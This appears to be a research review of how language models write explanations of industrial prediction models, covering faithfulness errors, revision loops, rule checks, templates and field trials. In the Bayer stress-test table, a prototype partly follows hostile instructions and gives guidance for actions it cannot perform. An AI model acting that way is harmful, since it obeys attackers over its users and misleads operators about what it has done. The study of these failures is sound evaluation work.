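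The lubrication interval is one of these features. If its negative sign comes from technicians greasing noisy bearings early, the prediction model has learned a habit of the maintenance crew. An engineer who noticed this could foresee that if staff cuts end early greasing, a long interval will no longer indicate a quiet bearing, and the model will underestimate the risk for neglected pumps. The explanation "The overdue lubrication adds to the risk" gives the engineer no reason to look into this. The engineer would also miss other surprising signs, which might come from swapped sensor cables or reveal something new about the process.

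Klymenko's results are a good argument against letting the language model overrule the record when common sense contradicts it. The detectors were right in 234 of 260 simulated incidents. Four language models had to identify the cause from the detectors' evidence, without seeing their decision, and the best of them, Qwen2.5 7B, got 154 correct. Letting it overrule the detectors would have corrected 9 of their 26 mistakes but changed 89 of their correct decisions. Stronger models might do better, but an engineer would still need to know what the detectors had decided.

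### Is disbelief enough to cause errors?

Language models can restate false information almost as faithfully as true information. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models turn short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak topics into sentences. Some lists were true, some had swapped names or dates, and some were about invented people and places. On a scale from 1 to 5, the false lists scored only 0.05 lower for faithfulness than the true ones. Llama 4 Scout corrected the date of a battle from 2013 to 1620, but such departures from the input barely affected the average.

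These scores came from Kimi K3, a language model whose ratings agreed well with human ones. Ratings from another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, agreed less well with human ones and showed a difference of 0.18. If the researchers had used only DeepSeek, they could have concluded that disbelief had a much stronger effect.

The models often failed to distinguish the true lists from the others, but this doesn't explain the result, because the larger models were also faithful to lists they had classified as false.

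A more likely explanation is that the task requires models to give reasons. "The battle took place in 2013" needs no justification, but a narrative about the pump has to connect 2,900 hours without grease to a lower risk, and many prompts also ask for a possible reason. Reasons for the expected sign are much easier to find, which would also explain why the narrating models in Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' experiment changed some reversed signs back. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, for example by asking for the same facts with and without reasons.

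A feature's name alone may lead a language model to expect a particular effect. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) examined language models that classified financial records and then reported how each feature had affected the result. It attributes the wrong signs in their reported effects to associations with the features' names. Gemma 2 9B's reports matched the SHAP values 50% of the time, and 57% when it also had to give its reasons.

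Step-by-step reasoning also helps less when the correct answer is counterintuitive. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested language models on the effects of policies. Step-by-step reasoning normally multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17, but by less than 5 for counterintuitive findings, apparently because the first step already favored the intuitive answer.

### Errors in conversation

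Assumptions about a chart can also lead a language model to reverse signs. Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, took 20 exchanges from an earlier study in which people had asked a program about a credit or diabetes prediction, with five exchanges for each of four types of explanation: SHAP, counterfactuals, similar cases and background knowledge. They compared the program's template answers with new answers from an OpenAI model, which the paper calls GPT-4.1 in one place and GPT-4o in another.

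Nine AI experts and eleven laypeople rated the answers from 1 to 5. They were told to count any information that was not in the context as incorrect, however plausible.

| | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| – SHAP | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
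| – Counterfactuals | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| – Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| – Background knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |

The experts found the language model's answers more useful but less accurate, especially for SHAP. The original system had flipped its SHAP charts so that positive bars always pointed toward the good outcome. The prompt explained this, but the language model sometimes reverted to the usual interpretation. The same error could occur if a plant listed effects on the pump's health instead of its risk. Vibration would then have an attribution of −0.30, and a language model that took the minus sign to mean "lowers the risk" would get every direction wrong. A program can prevent this error by writing "raises the risk" in the record.

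The background knowledge was already in sentences, which the language model only had to rephrase, and its answers were as accurate as the templates.

The exact ratings may be unreliable. The experts' score of 2.35 comes from 20 ratings of only five answers. Because of technical problems, only three experts and four laypeople rated all 20 exchanges, so the researchers added raters to fill the gaps. The raters also disagreed widely about factual correctness. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the experts scored 0.02 and the laypeople 0.04, even though the researchers used only the three raters in each group who agreed most. The experts agreed somewhat more about SHAP, at 0.30. The SHAP problem itself is real, since Feustel and colleagues could point to the misread charts.

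Laypeople generally preferred the language model's answers to the templates, even for SHAP. The templates were sometimes technical and clumsy, which may have helped the language model. But a plant can't rely on its readers to notice a wrong sign in a well-written answer.

### Sending drafts back for correction

A program can check each draft and return it to the narrating model with a list of errors. The most detailed test of this process is *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, by He and Martens. They used 100 predictions, 20 each about exam results, football awards, credit, diabetes and strokes. An older model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, wrote the first drafts in four runs. He and Martens chose the worst run, in which 31 drafts contained errors, to leave more room for improvement.

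All five designs have a narrator, which revises the draft, and a checker, which combines an extraction model with a script. The checker reports which feature has an error and whether the error is in its rank, sign or value.

- The basic design has only these two parts.
- The critic design adds instructions for fixing each error, such as moving a sentence or changing "positive" to "negative". A language model summarizes them.
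- The critic-rule design gives the same instructions without the language-model summary.
- The coherent and coherent-rule designs each add a style editor to one of the critic designs. The editor is a language model that suggests better transitions and structure.

He and Martens ran every design with five language models, using the same model for every role in a run. Four of the models came out in 2025 and the fifth, Llama 3.3, in late 2024. The table shows how many of the 100 narratives the checker still flagged after two revisions. The number after each arrow is the count when all five models voted on what each narrative stated.

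| Design | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral Medium 3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 → 1 | 6 → 4 | 14 → 15 | 21 → 7 | 23 → 15 |
| Critic | 9 → 6 | 9 → 7 | 5 → 9 | 8 → 3 | 13 → 7 |
| Critic-rule | 8 → 6 | 10 → 8 | 7 → 7 | 5 → 8 | 12 → 8 |
| Coherent | 28 → 23 | 25 → 17 | 21 → 23 | 47 → 40 | 28 → 26 |
| Coherent-rule | 25 → 20 | 24 → 14 | 24 → 32 | 41 → 39 | 35 → 27 |

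With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the basic loop cut flagged narratives from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. Claude and GPT-5 could usually find the right answer themselves because the narrator's prompt still included the SHAP table. The other three models needed more explicit feedback. In 10 of DeepSeek's 14 remaining failures with the basic design, the checker had identified the error but not how to fix it. With the critic, DeepSeek's remaining failures fell to 5. The plain script did about as well as the language-model summary, so a plant can omit the summary step.

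He and Martens read the narratives that were still flagged and assigned each one to its main cause.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Unclear correction | The checker reported a wrong savings value but not the right one, and the error remained. |
| Extraction mistake | The text was arguably right, but the extraction model misread it. |
| Counterintuitive effect | A lack of family support raised a student's predicted chances, but the text called it a drawback. |
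| Misleading style advice | The style editor asked for a change that contradicted the SHAP table. |
| Unexplained slip | The narrating model had the right information and still made a mistake. |

Unexplained slips were the most common cause of errors in the first drafts, and counterintuitive effects were the other main cause. The loops corrected most errors of both kinds, so a narrating model will often state a surprising sign correctly once a program has flagged the mistake. This is useful in the pump example, because the sign of the lubrication effect is easy to check automatically.

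### Why better prose meant worse facts

With the style editor, Claude's loops left 28 and 25 flagged narratives, hardly fewer than the 30 they started with. In the coherent design, sign accuracy rose from 0.958 to 0.980, but accuracy on the order of the features (rank accuracy) fell from 0.905 to 0.860. The editor's prompt included the narrative and a definition of coherence but not the SHAP table. The editor might therefore suggest grouping all the favorable features together, which reads better but changes their order. The narrator received this advice along with the factual corrections, and nothing indicated which should take priority. These designs also always ran for the full number of rounds, so the editor's advice could introduce errors into narratives that were already correct.

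Suppose the pump's attributions were +0.30 for vibration, −0.15 for temperature and +0.12 for load. A text that lists them in order of importance has to give a reason for the alarm, then one against it, then another for it. A style editor would probably move load next to vibration, and readers could then think load was the second most important factor. Calling temperature "the second-largest effect" would prevent this, wherever the sentence appears. Some of the lost rank accuracy may therefore reflect an order that readers could misunderstand rather than a false claim.

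Other edits changed the content. One draft suggested that a student's perfect attendance "may signal other unmeasured factors", but the editor's version stated as fact that the prediction model associated zero absences with such factors. This turned a guess into an unsupported causal claim without affecting the scores that would be given for rank, sign and value accuracy.

Style editing would probably do less harm if the editor had the record. The reviewer in Musicco and colleagues' system, also a language model, receives the full record and checks facts and style together. It flagged the misleading heading in the stroke narrative, and its feedback was to separate the features that raised the estimate from those that lowered it.

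### Voting and further revisions

When all five models voted on what a narrative said, results improved in most of the experiments. Voting reduces the false alarms that lead to pointless revisions, though it doesn't make the narrating model better at writing.

A majority vote can also overrule the best extraction model. If five models are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 94% of the time, but a single model that is right 97% of the time would still do better. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was right in 13 of the 18 hard cases where the vote failed. With the critic design, voting raised the number of flagged narratives from 5 to 9. A plant should therefore compare the extraction models on its own narratives before combining them by vote.

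When He and Martens ran the critic-rule design for nine revisions, most models stopped improving after two, though Llama needed about six. At the end, the five systems together still flagged 27 narratives. The extraction model was at fault in 23 of these, so further revisions would only have changed text that was arguably already right. The corrections for the other four were unclear.

The quality of the first draft made a bigger difference. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp wrote its own first drafts, all 100 final narratives were faithful as far as the system could detect. A manual check showed that the one remaining alarm was false. GPT-5 reached an overall accuracy of 0.987 when it started with the best available drafts and 0.955 with the worst.

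For all these figures, the same extraction model, or group of models, both guided the revisions and scored the result, so any error it missed counted as a success. It also raised false alarms, so the true number of faulty narratives for Claude could be above or below 3.

### Prompts and example narratives

A more detailed prompt prevents many errors before any checking. In the tool-wear study, Chen and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 2026 model, the same records with a one-line request and with detailed instructions. The detailed instructions raised the number of fully faithful reports from 0 to 550 out of 552. The zero overstates the problem because a report also had to include the recommended action, which the short prompt didn't ask for. Without that requirement, 126 of the short prompt's reports would have passed.

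Telling a model to trust the data isn't enough. When Kochelka and colleagues instructed their models to treat every fact as authoritative and not to correct it, faithfulness hardly changed. Chen and colleagues used a much more specific prompt that included the direction of each trend and effect in words, so the language model didn't have to work it out from the numbers. This should prevent misread signs and charts, but it can't stop a model from adding a cause, so the prompt has to forbid that separately.

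Example narratives improved the style in Zytek and colleagues' tests but apparently reduced accuracy somewhat. If the examples contain only expected effects, the narrating model also has no pattern to follow for a surprising effect. It would make sense to include an example of a surprising effect, such as the lubrication interval, that states the sign plainly and gives no reason for it, though these studies didn't test this.

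### Checks that can reject a narrative

A plant can also refuse to show any text that fails a check. In Klymenko's system, each explanation has to pass six rules:

- It has the required format.
- It names the cause that the detectors decided on.
- Every number in it matches a number in the record.
- The recommended check is suitable for that cause.
- No sentence asserts a different cause.
- It has at most 80 words.

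If the text breaks a rule or the language model doesn't respond, the operator sees a rule template instead.

The rule for numbers allows rounding. A number $x$ written with $d$ decimal places passes if the record contains some number $a$ with

$$|x-a|\le \tfrac12\cdot10^{-d}.$$

For the pump, "about 7 mm/s" passes because 7 differs from 7.1 by 0.1, which is less than 0.5.

Four small language models wrote 1,300 explanations under these rules. All but four explanations passed, and those four lacked only a closing bracket. Klymenko then read 50 of the accepted explanations and found 4 unfaithful, all among the 20 from Qwen2.5 7B. The errors included confusing noise with bias, which the rules can't detect because both count as instrument faults. The sample is small and was rated by the system's own developer, but it shows that explanations can pass such checks and still be unfaithful.

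Explanations with very little information can also pass the rules. Only 14% of the explanations by Llama 3.2, the smallest model, included a measurement from the evidence, compared with 65% for Qwen2.5 32B. Klymenko read ten of Llama 3.2's explanations, and eight merely restated the definition of the cause. A plant that wants useful explanations therefore has to require certain content as well as forbid errors.

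The audit in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) does both. The text has to give the value and signed contribution of every feature it cites, and the contributions, together with the base value and any remainder, have to add up to the estimate. If a narrative about the pump turned lubrication's −0.05 into +0.05, the total would be

$$0.10+0.30+0.15+0.12+0.05=0.72,$$

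but the estimate is 0.62, so the narrative would fail. The check needs SHAP values or other attributions that add up. It would miss two errors that cancel out, but comparing each contribution with the record would catch those as well.

*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) compares the language model's overall assessment of a machine, such as "needs attention", with the result of fixed rules. Engineers can use the disagreements to improve the prompt. The comparison can catch errors in the overall assessment, but not in the individual reasons given for it.

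### Leaving the facts to a program

Musicco and colleagues' system prevents any change to the record, yet the draft about stroke risk still had two directions wrong. To keep the critical parts of the text accurate, such as "lowers the estimate by 5 points", a program has to write them and leave only the connecting sentences to the language model. The numbers and signs are then as reliable as the record, but the model can still add a cause or a misleading "most importantly" in the connecting sentences.

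A rule template removes this risk too. Programming mistakes remain possible, but they affect every narrative in the same way, so they are easier to find and fix. However, people find template text less helpful. Experts in Feustel and colleagues' study rated the templates 4.54 for factual correctness but only 2.94 for usefulness. Templates are therefore a good fallback when a narrative fails its checks, and perhaps the better choice for short alarms that leave little to explain.

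Maintenance engineers could list whether they expect each feature to raise or lower the prediction, and a program could flag any attribution with the opposite sign. The narrative would then have to include a fixed sentence such as "Contrary to expectation, the long interval since lubrication lowers the estimate, and the data do not show why." The language model would no longer have to reconcile the sign with common sense, and the engineer would know which result to investigate.

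## What have trials on industrial tasks shown?

Industrial trials provide fairly good evidence that a current language model can put facts into words with very few errors once a program has worked them out. Engineers prefer the resulting reports to template text, although a better template removes most of the difference. There is much less evidence about everyday use in factories, because most researchers tested recorded or simulated cases, and the people who rated the text were usually engineers or AI specialists, not machine operators.

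### Who decides what to do with the tool?

The most thorough trial is the tool-wear study by Chen and colleagues. Their program chooses the recommended action before the language model starts writing. It first flags the case for review if the neural network's probability is below 0.85 or if a second classifier gives a different result. The second classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It uses all 84 features of the current cutting pass, whereas the network uses ten features over seven passes, so the two are less likely to make the same mistake. A fixed rule then sets the action code.

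| Review flag | Predicted wear | Action code |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | Any | Review now |
| Not raised | Severe | Replace |
| Not raised | Incipient or normal | Continue |

The language model has to report this code and can't change it.

The network made 10 mistakes in 920 test predictions. The system flagged 9 of them, along with 31 correct predictions, so an engineer who responded to every flag would find a mistake a little more than one time in five. In the unflagged mistake, the network classified a normally worn tool as severely worn with high confidence.

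Chen and colleagues also tried the system with a less accurate prediction model, on 146 records that NASA had published from a different milling machine. This model was wrong 25 times. The flag, now based on the probability alone, caught 24 of those mistakes, including all nine cases in which the model had underestimated severe wear. In one case, the model classified a normally worn tool as severely worn with a probability of 0.68. The top features all supported the wrong answer, so the low probability was the only warning an engineer would have had.

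### One wrong number in 1,645 reports

Three language models each wrote one report for each of 552 evidence records. A script checked each report against its record, comparing about 20 numbers and every statement about the wear state, the trends and the effects of the features. A report failed if it had a single mismatch. Two of the researchers read 100 reports and agreed with the script every time.

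| Language model | Fully faithful reports | Timeouts | Unreadable reports | Reports with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 550 of 552 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 543 of 552 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 551 of 552 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In Van den Bulck and colleagues' study of loan applicants and students, the same Claude model got more than 7% of the ranks wrong. The tasks and measures differ, but the gap is probably due largely to Chen and colleagues' prompt, which stated every direction in words.

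Their script relies on reports having a predictable format. For free text, *A Semantic Evaluation Approach for Improving the Reliability of LLM Outputs* (2026) proposes comparing each sentence about a machine with reference sentences and labeling it consistent, contradictory or borderline. The researchers tested this only on example sentences they had constructed, so it's unclear how well it would work on real reports.

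### How much did the language model add?

Three machining engineers, each with more than ten years in the industry, rated reports on 100 of the records. For each record, they read the reports from DeepSeek, the basic template and the enhanced template in random order. They didn't know which method had produced which report or how worn the tool really was. They scored each report from 1 to 5 on four questions, including whether it told them what to do next (actionability) and how confident they would be in deciding whether to replace the tool.

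| | Basic template | Enhanced template | Language model | Gain recovered by enhanced template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 3.12 | 3.82 | 4.03 | 77% |
| Overall quality | 3.06 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 59% |
| Clarity | 3.18 | 3.77 | 4.16 | 60% |
| Decision confidence | 2.98 | 3.58 | 3.92 | 64% |

The last column is the enhanced template's improvement over the basic one, divided by the language model's improvement. For decision confidence, this is

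$$\frac{3.58-2.98}{3.92-2.98}=\frac{0.60}{0.94}=64\%.$$

All three texts contain the same facts. The enhanced template only arranges them better than the basic one, using a rule for each kind of evidence that a programmer has to write only once. If Chen and colleagues had compared the language model only with the basic template, they would have credited the model with the whole gain.

The language model still did better on all four questions. Its advantage was smallest for actionability, where every version follows the same action code, and largest for overall quality. Chen and colleagues think the advantage came from the model's ability to relate attributions to trends, which the template's separate rules can't do. They also point out that fixing all the facts in advance limits how much a language model can contribute.

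The language model took about 10 seconds to write a report, while a template took less than a hundredth of a second. Both are fast enough for a machine whose cutting passes start at least 30 seconds apart. With only three wear states and five listed features, a good template may well be enough.

The statistical tests leave little doubt that these three engineers preferred the language model's reports. However, the tests account for variation among the 100 records but not among engineers, so a different group could have different preferences. The engineers also rated how confident they would feel, which doesn't show whether they would make the right decision.

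### What happens with a new tool?

The network's headline result is a macro F1 score of 98.38%. For each wear state, precision $P$ is the share of predictions of that state that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of actual cases that the network finds. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The macro F1 score averages the F1 scores for the three states, so a rare state counts as much as a common one. A program that always answered "normal" would be right for 59% of the passes but have a macro F1 score of 25%.

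When Chen and colleagues trained the network on two tools and tested it on the third, the score fell to 55.91%. The first score was higher mainly because they had randomly assigned 80% of the cutting passes to training and 20% to testing, so passes from the same tool ended up in both sets. The network classifies pass 100 using passes 94 to 100, and its training data probably included passes 93 to 99 or 95 to 101, with almost the same wear. The first test therefore mostly measured how well the network could identify a point in the life of a tool it had been trained on.

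The average vibration readings may make this easier. They reflect sensor drift, which builds up with cutting time, so the network may partly be using them to estimate how long the tool has been cutting. That estimate is misleading on another tool, because tools wear at different speeds. One of the three tools left the incipient state at pass 16 and another at pass 69, so at pass 40 the correct answer was "normal" for the first and "incipient" for the second.

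Another test fits this explanation. When Chen and colleagues redefined the three states by pass number instead of measured wear and added force and acoustic sensors, the score on unseen tools rose to 92%. But the extra sensors barely helped when the labels were based on wear, which is what an operator needs to know when deciding whether to replace a tool.

Plants regularly fit new tools, so 55.91% is the more relevant figure. Chen and colleagues are right that the lower accuracy doesn't affect their fact checks, since a report can describe a wrong prediction faithfully, but it does affect how useful the reports are. The engineers rated reports based on a network that was nearly always right, and nobody has measured how many mistakes the review flag would catch on an unseen tool. If it missed many, a report that made engineers more confident would do harm.

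### Letting people ask their own questions

In *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability*, Bayer, Lohr and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that lets people ask their own questions, whereas an evidence record covers only those its designer foresaw. The questions concern a robot arm that puts screws into holes at various angles, and a model that predicts whether a placement will succeed from the screw's geometry and the arm's settings.

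The facts are in a knowledge graph, a network of linked items such as tasks, datasets, prediction models and hardware, along with the results of explainers such as SHAP. If someone asks which tasks depend on a certain dataset, a language model (GPT-4o, from 2024) first picks the type of item, here "dataset", and then the particular dataset. It then follows the links, requesting more items until it either signals that it has enough or finds nothing new. The retrieved facts go into the prompt for the answer.

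This is more flexible than a fixed record, but because the language model controls when the search stops, its answer can match everything it retrieved and still miss something important. In Chen and colleagues' system, by contrast, a program selects the facts the language model receives.

Twenty people who work with AI rated the answers for helpfulness, structure and length. Each rated eight answers in the role of a developer and eight in the role of a worker. Scores were middling to high for both roles. They varied more in the worker role, where length scores also fell as the questions became more complex. The raters wanted a short summary first and said some technical terms needed explaining.

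The raters were AI professionals imagining what production workers would want, so the results don't show what workers themselves think of the answers. The raters probably know most of the terms that would confuse a real worker. Their ratings also provide no evidence of accuracy, because the researchers had checked beforehand that every answer was correct. The researchers' check of "consistency" compares the raters' scores across questions and does not test whether the prototype would give the same answer twice.

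The more informative part is a stress test with 24 awkward questions in seven categories.

| Type of question | What the prototype did |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Usually assumed one meaning without asking |
| Based on a false premise | Mostly corrected it using the graph |
| Outside its subject | Refused clear cases, but often attempted broad or abstract ones |
| Absolute or biased in its wording | Challenged the wording in some cases and accepted it in others |
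| Asking for an action | Often gave guidance for things it couldn't do |
| Combining several facts | Mostly gave consistent answers if the graph had the data |
| Containing hostile instructions | Followed them in part in some cases |

One of the ambiguous questions was "What task is easier?" The prototype answered that picking up screws was easier than placing them, without asking what "easier" meant. One of its reasons was that the graph listed no prediction models for picking, which it took as a sign that the task was simple, but the researchers may not have built one. The same reasoning could lead a language model to treat a missing temperature reading for the pump as evidence that the temperature is normal.

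Overstated abilities could be more dangerous in a plant, where an operator who asked such a system to stop a pump and received a confident reply might leave the pump running. Bayer and colleagues describe the results in words instead of counts, and there were only three or four questions of each type on average, so the table shows what can go wrong but not how often. These tests still cover a risk that the scripted checks leave out, because Chen and colleagues' language model was never asked a question.

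### Scheduling without an explainer

Powell and Riccardi (2025), in *Generating textual explanations for scheduling systems*, gave the language models even more to do, because there was no explainer and the models had to work out the answers from tables. The study used ten standard test problems in job-shop scheduling, in which up to 30 jobs each have to pass through up to 20 machines. A machine can process only one job at a time, and a job can be on only one machine at a time. GPT-4 and LLaMA 3.1 received the start and processing times and a question, such as whether a certain job could take ten minutes longer on a certain machine. They had to answer yes or no and give a reason.

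Suppose job 5 is on machine 3 from minute 100 to minute 140, the next job on that machine starts at minute 155, and job 5 is due to start on machine 7 at minute 145. Machine 3 is free for another ten minutes, but job 5 would then have to be on two machines at once. If nothing else in the schedule can move, job 5 can't run ten minutes longer on machine 3. Powell and Riccardi checked the answers to such questions with a program, which can settle them by comparing a few numbers.

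| Question | GPT-4 correct | LLaMA 3.1 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Can two jobs or times be swapped? | 67% | 17% |
| Can a time be increased? | 60% | 33% |
| Can a time be reduced? | 49% | 57% |
| Average | 59% | 35% |

Random guessing would be right about half the time, so LLaMA's 17% suggests that it consistently favored the wrong answer. Two of Klymenko's four small models behaved similarly. When given only raw sensor readings to diagnose a fault, one identified the instrument as the cause in 258 of 260 incidents and the other in 259.

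These problems did not show in the wording. On a scale where 1 means identical, answers to the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.81 for LLaMA. Powell and Riccardi treat this as a measure of consistency, but the job and machine numbers changed each time, so they were comparing answers to different questions. Opposite answers, such as "Yes, job 5 can take longer" and "No, job 5 can't take longer", would also count as similar. Both models also named the right jobs and machines almost every time, which makes a wrong answer look well founded.

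GPT-4 dates from 2023 and LLaMA 3.1 from 2024, and current models would very likely do much better. Even so, a program that can check the answer can also supply it, so the language model only has to explain the answer.

### Explaining a recommended setting

Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, did use a program for the calculation. They worked with the equipment maker Weir on a machine that crushes ore between two rotating rolls. An optimizer recommends a pressure and a roll speed to meet targets for output and fineness. The operator wants to know why a recommendation changes, so each attribution here is an input's share of the change in the recommended setting.

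Computing these attributions with KernelSHAP took about six minutes, because it had to rerun the optimizer for many combinations of inputs. The researchers found a shortcut. The optimizer picks the setting $p^*$ that minimizes a loss $L$, which measures how far the machine is from its targets. At the minimum, the slope of $L$ with respect to $p$ is zero, and this makes it possible to calculate how the best setting changes with an input $s$:

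$$\frac{\partial p^*}{\partial s}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial p^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial p\,\partial s}.$$

For example, if $L=(p-2s)^2$, the best setting is $p^*=2s$, which rises by 2 when $s$ rises by 1. The formula gives the same result, $-\tfrac12\times(-4)=2$. Adding up such effects between the old and the new operating point gives the attributions. The calculation took about eight seconds and produced almost the same values as KernelSHAP. The shortcut doesn't work when the recommended setting is at one of the machine's limits, a case operators may particularly want explained.

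GPT-5 then wrote the narrative. In one example, the optimizer lowered the pressure by 3 bar. According to the narrative, a coarser product target accounted for a reduction of about 3.5 bar, because the machine "does not need to crush as hard", and coarser ore offset about 0.5 bar of that. Chen and colleagues would not have allowed the explanation about crushing, because it gives a physical cause. It is better supported here because the optimizer uses a physical model of the crushing process, whereas the tool-wear network has only learned patterns in vibration data.

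Two process engineers and a specialist in these machines gave informal feedback. They found the narratives helpful and accurate, but they skipped the detailed attributions and looked for the recommendation. One couldn't understand the section on SHAP values. The reviewers also preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar". The researchers therefore put a one-sentence summary first and left out the raw SHAP values, which matches what Bayer and colleagues' raters wanted. The researchers' conclusion also mentions feedback from plant operators, but none of the three reviewers they describe was an operator.

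### Adding interactions to the evidence

In optical networks, a prediction model can estimate how many errors a light signal will pick up on a route before engineers set it up. Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks*, tested whether explanations of such estimates improve if the language model also receives SHAP interaction values. These measure how much two features together change an estimate beyond the sum of their separate effects. In the pump example, vibration alone raises the estimate by 0.26 and temperature alone by 0.11, but together they raise it by 0.45, so the interaction is 0.08.

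The researchers used a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1 to explain 40 predictions, once with a plain prompt and SHAP values and once with a structured prompt that included the interactions. Two senior researchers in the field rated the explanations in random order without seeing each other's scores.

| | Plain prompt | Structured prompt with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.3% | 97.5% |
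| Covers the most important points | 88.8% | 95.0% |
| Usefulness (0 to 5) | 3.77 | 4.38 |

Two people rating 40 explanations make 80 judgments, so the difference in correctness is a single judgment, 78 instead of 77. The gain in usefulness is larger, but the researchers changed the prompt and the evidence at the same time. The interactions may have helped, or the better instructions may have produced most of the gain, as in Chen and colleagues' study.

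If a feature seems to reduce errors when an expert would expect the opposite, the structured prompt also requires the language model to look for the reason in the interaction values and revise its conclusion. This is better than leaving the model to guess, because the record contains evidence about the reason. But it could encourage the model to explain away a surprising sign, and the results don't separate surprising effects from expected ones.

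### When researchers test everything except the text

*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* reports stability scores for the explainer, SHAP, rather than the narratives. Its researchers trained neural networks to detect faults in power lines and predict the energy use of buildings, then altered the inputs slightly and measured how much the SHAP values changed relative to their size. The stability score, where 1 means no change, was 0.998 for the power lines and 0.719 for the buildings. The buildings' SHAP values changed by an average of 28% of their size, so two nearly identical buildings could get noticeably different explanations. A random forest trained on the same buildings scored 0.982, so changing the prediction model might improve the narratives more than refining the prompt would.

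The researchers didn't evaluate the language model's text. They included the stability and fidelity scores in the model's input as measures of reliability, and a reader could easily assume that the scores apply to the text too. They also prompted the model for possible biases, although the record has little information about them, which makes speculation more likely.

A single accuracy figure can also be hard to interpret. In *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells* (2026), a language model receives sensor measurements and descriptions of known problems, justifies the labels assigned by a conventional classifier, and rejects those it finds implausible. Its precision in validating the labels was 91%. Whether this is useful depends on the original labels, because if 91% of them were already right, approving every label would achieve the same precision.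 The conventional system was the better classifier, so the language model's main contribution is the written justification.

*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a better measure to test explanations in the inspection of product images. In an online study, 32 participants judged whether a prediction was right and whether its explanation was helpful. The researchers counted an explanation as misleading if a participant found it helpful but misjudged the prediction. This happened in 3.1% of responses for their own system, whose explanations come from the same concept scores as its predictions. The figures were 11.7% and 18.4% for two systems that put their predictions into words afterward. One of those two was rated slightly more helpful than the researchers' system, so measuring only helpfulness would have favored a system that misled people more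 often.

### What the trials covered

The table compares what the trials tested. "Real operators" means people who run the equipment in question, and "live decisions" means decisions about equipment in use.

| Trial | Task | Explainer | Faithfulness | Run-to-run consistency | Fairness | Real operators | Live decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Tool wear | Ablation | Yes | No | No | No (3 engineers) | No |
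| Bayer and colleagues | Screw placement | Stored results, such as SHAP values | Partly | No | No | No (20 AI professionals) | No |
| Powell and Riccardi | Scheduling | None | No (yes/no answers only) | No (wording only) | No | No | No |
| Darm and colleagues | Ore grinding | GradientSHAP | Informally | No | No | No (3 experts) | No |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Optical networks | SHAP with interactions | Yes | No | No | No (2 researchers) | No |
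| *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* | Power faults, building energy | SHAP and LIME | No (attributions only) | No (attributions only) | No | No | No |
| Klymenko | Sensor faults | Rule-based detectors | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |

Klymenko came closest to testing run-to-run consistency. He sent the same 260 incidents to the same language model through two software libraries, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed. The two explanations were identical for 206 incidents. With one library, 39 explanations quoted a measurement, and with the other, 40 did. Most of the differences may therefore have been harmless, but he didn't compare the claims in each pair.

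Klymenko also tested what happens when the language model is unavailable. In 40 simulated failures, the system always fell back on a template within 10.3 seconds. Without a failure, the smallest model took 0.23 seconds to respond, while the largest, which wrote the most specific text, took about 15. He suggests showing the template at once and replacing it when the model's explanation arrives.

*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* describes a system already in use with companies' maintenance-management software. A program assembles the evidence and suppresses conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. The researchers report from case studies that the system runs reliably even when data are missing, while people still make the decisions. This is good evidence that such a system can work outside a laboratory. To find out whether it leads to better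 maintenance, a company would have to compare similar machines with and without it.

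## Do narratives serve different groups of people equally well?

None of the industrial trials compared narratives between groups of people, so the evidence comes from decisions about borrowers, employees and students. Weaker narrating models misread certain feature values that are more common in some groups than others. More accurate models can still change what they write, and how positive it sounds, when the prompt includes a person's race, sex, age or health.

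### Explainers can be less accurate for some groups

A narrative can be unfair even before the language model writes it, because the attributions may describe the prediction model better for some people than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested this on public data about incomes, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. LIME imitates a prediction model with a simpler one, so the researchers measured how often the two models gave the same answer for each sex or racial group. With a neural network that predicted who would pass the bar exam, the two models agreed 21.4 percentage points less often for the worst-served racial group than on average. In the income data, the gap between women and men was 20.6 points. The other six combinations of dataset and prediction model had gaps of at most 2.4 points.

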